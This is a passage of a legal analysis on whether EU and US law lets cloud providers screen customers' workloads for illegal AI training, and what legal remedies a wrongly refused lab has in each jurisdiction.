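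The Court of Justice explained the earlier version of this ban in *Scarlet Extended* (2011). A Belgian music rights society wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated songs, indefinitely and at the provider's expense. The Court refused because the filter would have been general monitoring and would have interfered too much with the customers' rights and the provider's freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. But in 2019 the Court allowed an order for Facebook to find and remove copies of a particular defamatory post, because Facebook knew exactly what to look for.

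An order to check whether one named customer is running a stolen model is therefore likely to be lawful, while a duty to classify every customer's workload probably isn't. The legality of a duty to examine only clusters above a high threshold is less clear. The EU would argue that it covers a handful of customers and that counting chips doesn't involve reading anyone's information. This argument is good for chip-hours but weaker for a classifier meant to find illegal training, because Article 8 also forbids a general duty to look for signs of illegal activity.

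The EU, but not a member state acting alone, could remove part of the obstacle by passing a new regulation, since the DSA is ordinary legislation. The Charter would still apply, and both the provider and the developer could invoke its freedom to conduct a business. But that freedom offers fairly weak protection, because the Court accepts many kinds of economic regulation if they pass the proportionality test described in the previous section.

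Providers may still look for illegal content voluntarily. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host doesn't lose its immunity from liability for customers' illegal content merely because it investigates in good faith. European cloud companies therefore don't have to choose between checking content and avoiding liability, as Prodigy and CompuServe had to in the 1990s.

### Whom can a refused customer sue?

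Suppose a cloud provider closes a lab's account because a classifier mistook a climate simulation for an illegal training run. The lab loses weeks of work, and its chances in court depend on why the provider acted.

| Reason for the refusal | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The provider misapplied a valid limit | The provider, if it broke the contract | The provider, if it broke the contract |
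| The provider obeyed an unlawful order | The agency, mainly to lift the order | The provider or the authority, with the EU courts deciding whether EU measures are valid |
| Officials applied informal pressure | The officials, if the lab can prove unlawful coercion | The authority, usually only for damages |
| The provider chose a stricter limit | Usually nobody | Usually nobody, unless the provider is dominant in its market |

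In the United States, a suspended customer often has a weak contract claim because cloud companies write their terms to let them suspend anyone they suspect of breaking the law. A new customer has no contract to sue under. It could bring an antitrust claim if several providers had agreed to refuse it, but a company acting alone is usually free to choose its customers. A statute that required the screening might also protect providers from lawsuits over honest mistakes, as bank reporting law does for banks.

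Suing the government is easier when there is an official order. If the order came from BIS, the lab would have to argue that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, because export control law rules out most other challenges. A foreign company with no property or presence in the United States generally can't rely on the constitutional argument.

If officials only phoned a cloud provider, a lab that was refused service must prove that the call caused the refusal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by social media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts, because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating and the users couldn't link particular removals to particular officials. A cloud provider may also have several reasons to refuse a lab, such as fear of penalties and competition with the lab.

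A lab that wins on the law may still not receive compensation. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Vullo*, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that the regulator was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018. Federal officials are even harder to sue for damages, so the lab's realistic aim is an injunction.

**In the EU**, the lab can sue the provider for breach of contract in a national court. If the provider says that an EU measure forced it to act, the national court can ask the Court of Justice whether the measure is valid. The lab can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure, but it normally has only two months to apply and must show that the measure affects it directly. A court cannot annul an informal request from the Commission because the request is not binding, so the lab would have to seek damages and prove a serious breach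 of EU law.

When an authority violates someone's rights under EU law, the Charter guarantees that person an effective remedy. In *UPC Telekabel* (2014), which concerned a court order to block a pirate website, the Court of Justice held that internet users must be able to challenge in court how their provider carried out the order. A cloud customer could argue for the same right when a provider applies an official computing limit. The DSA also requires hosts to give reasons when they suspend a customer because the customer's material is illegal or breaches their terms. That would help a lab whose provider closed its account over stored code or data, but not a lab that the provider refused to accept as a customer.

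The governments answer that a computing supplier isn't a court, and that a screening system can't work if every refusal leads to a trial. A quick appeal to the regulator would meet much of this concern. The FCC already combines private administration with appeals, since its contractor handles the routine work and the agency reconsiders disputed decisions. But such an appeal can correct only mistakes in applying the official limit. It wouldn't help a customer whose supplier chose a stricter limit of its own, unless the law also required suppliers to serve customers the regulator had cleared.
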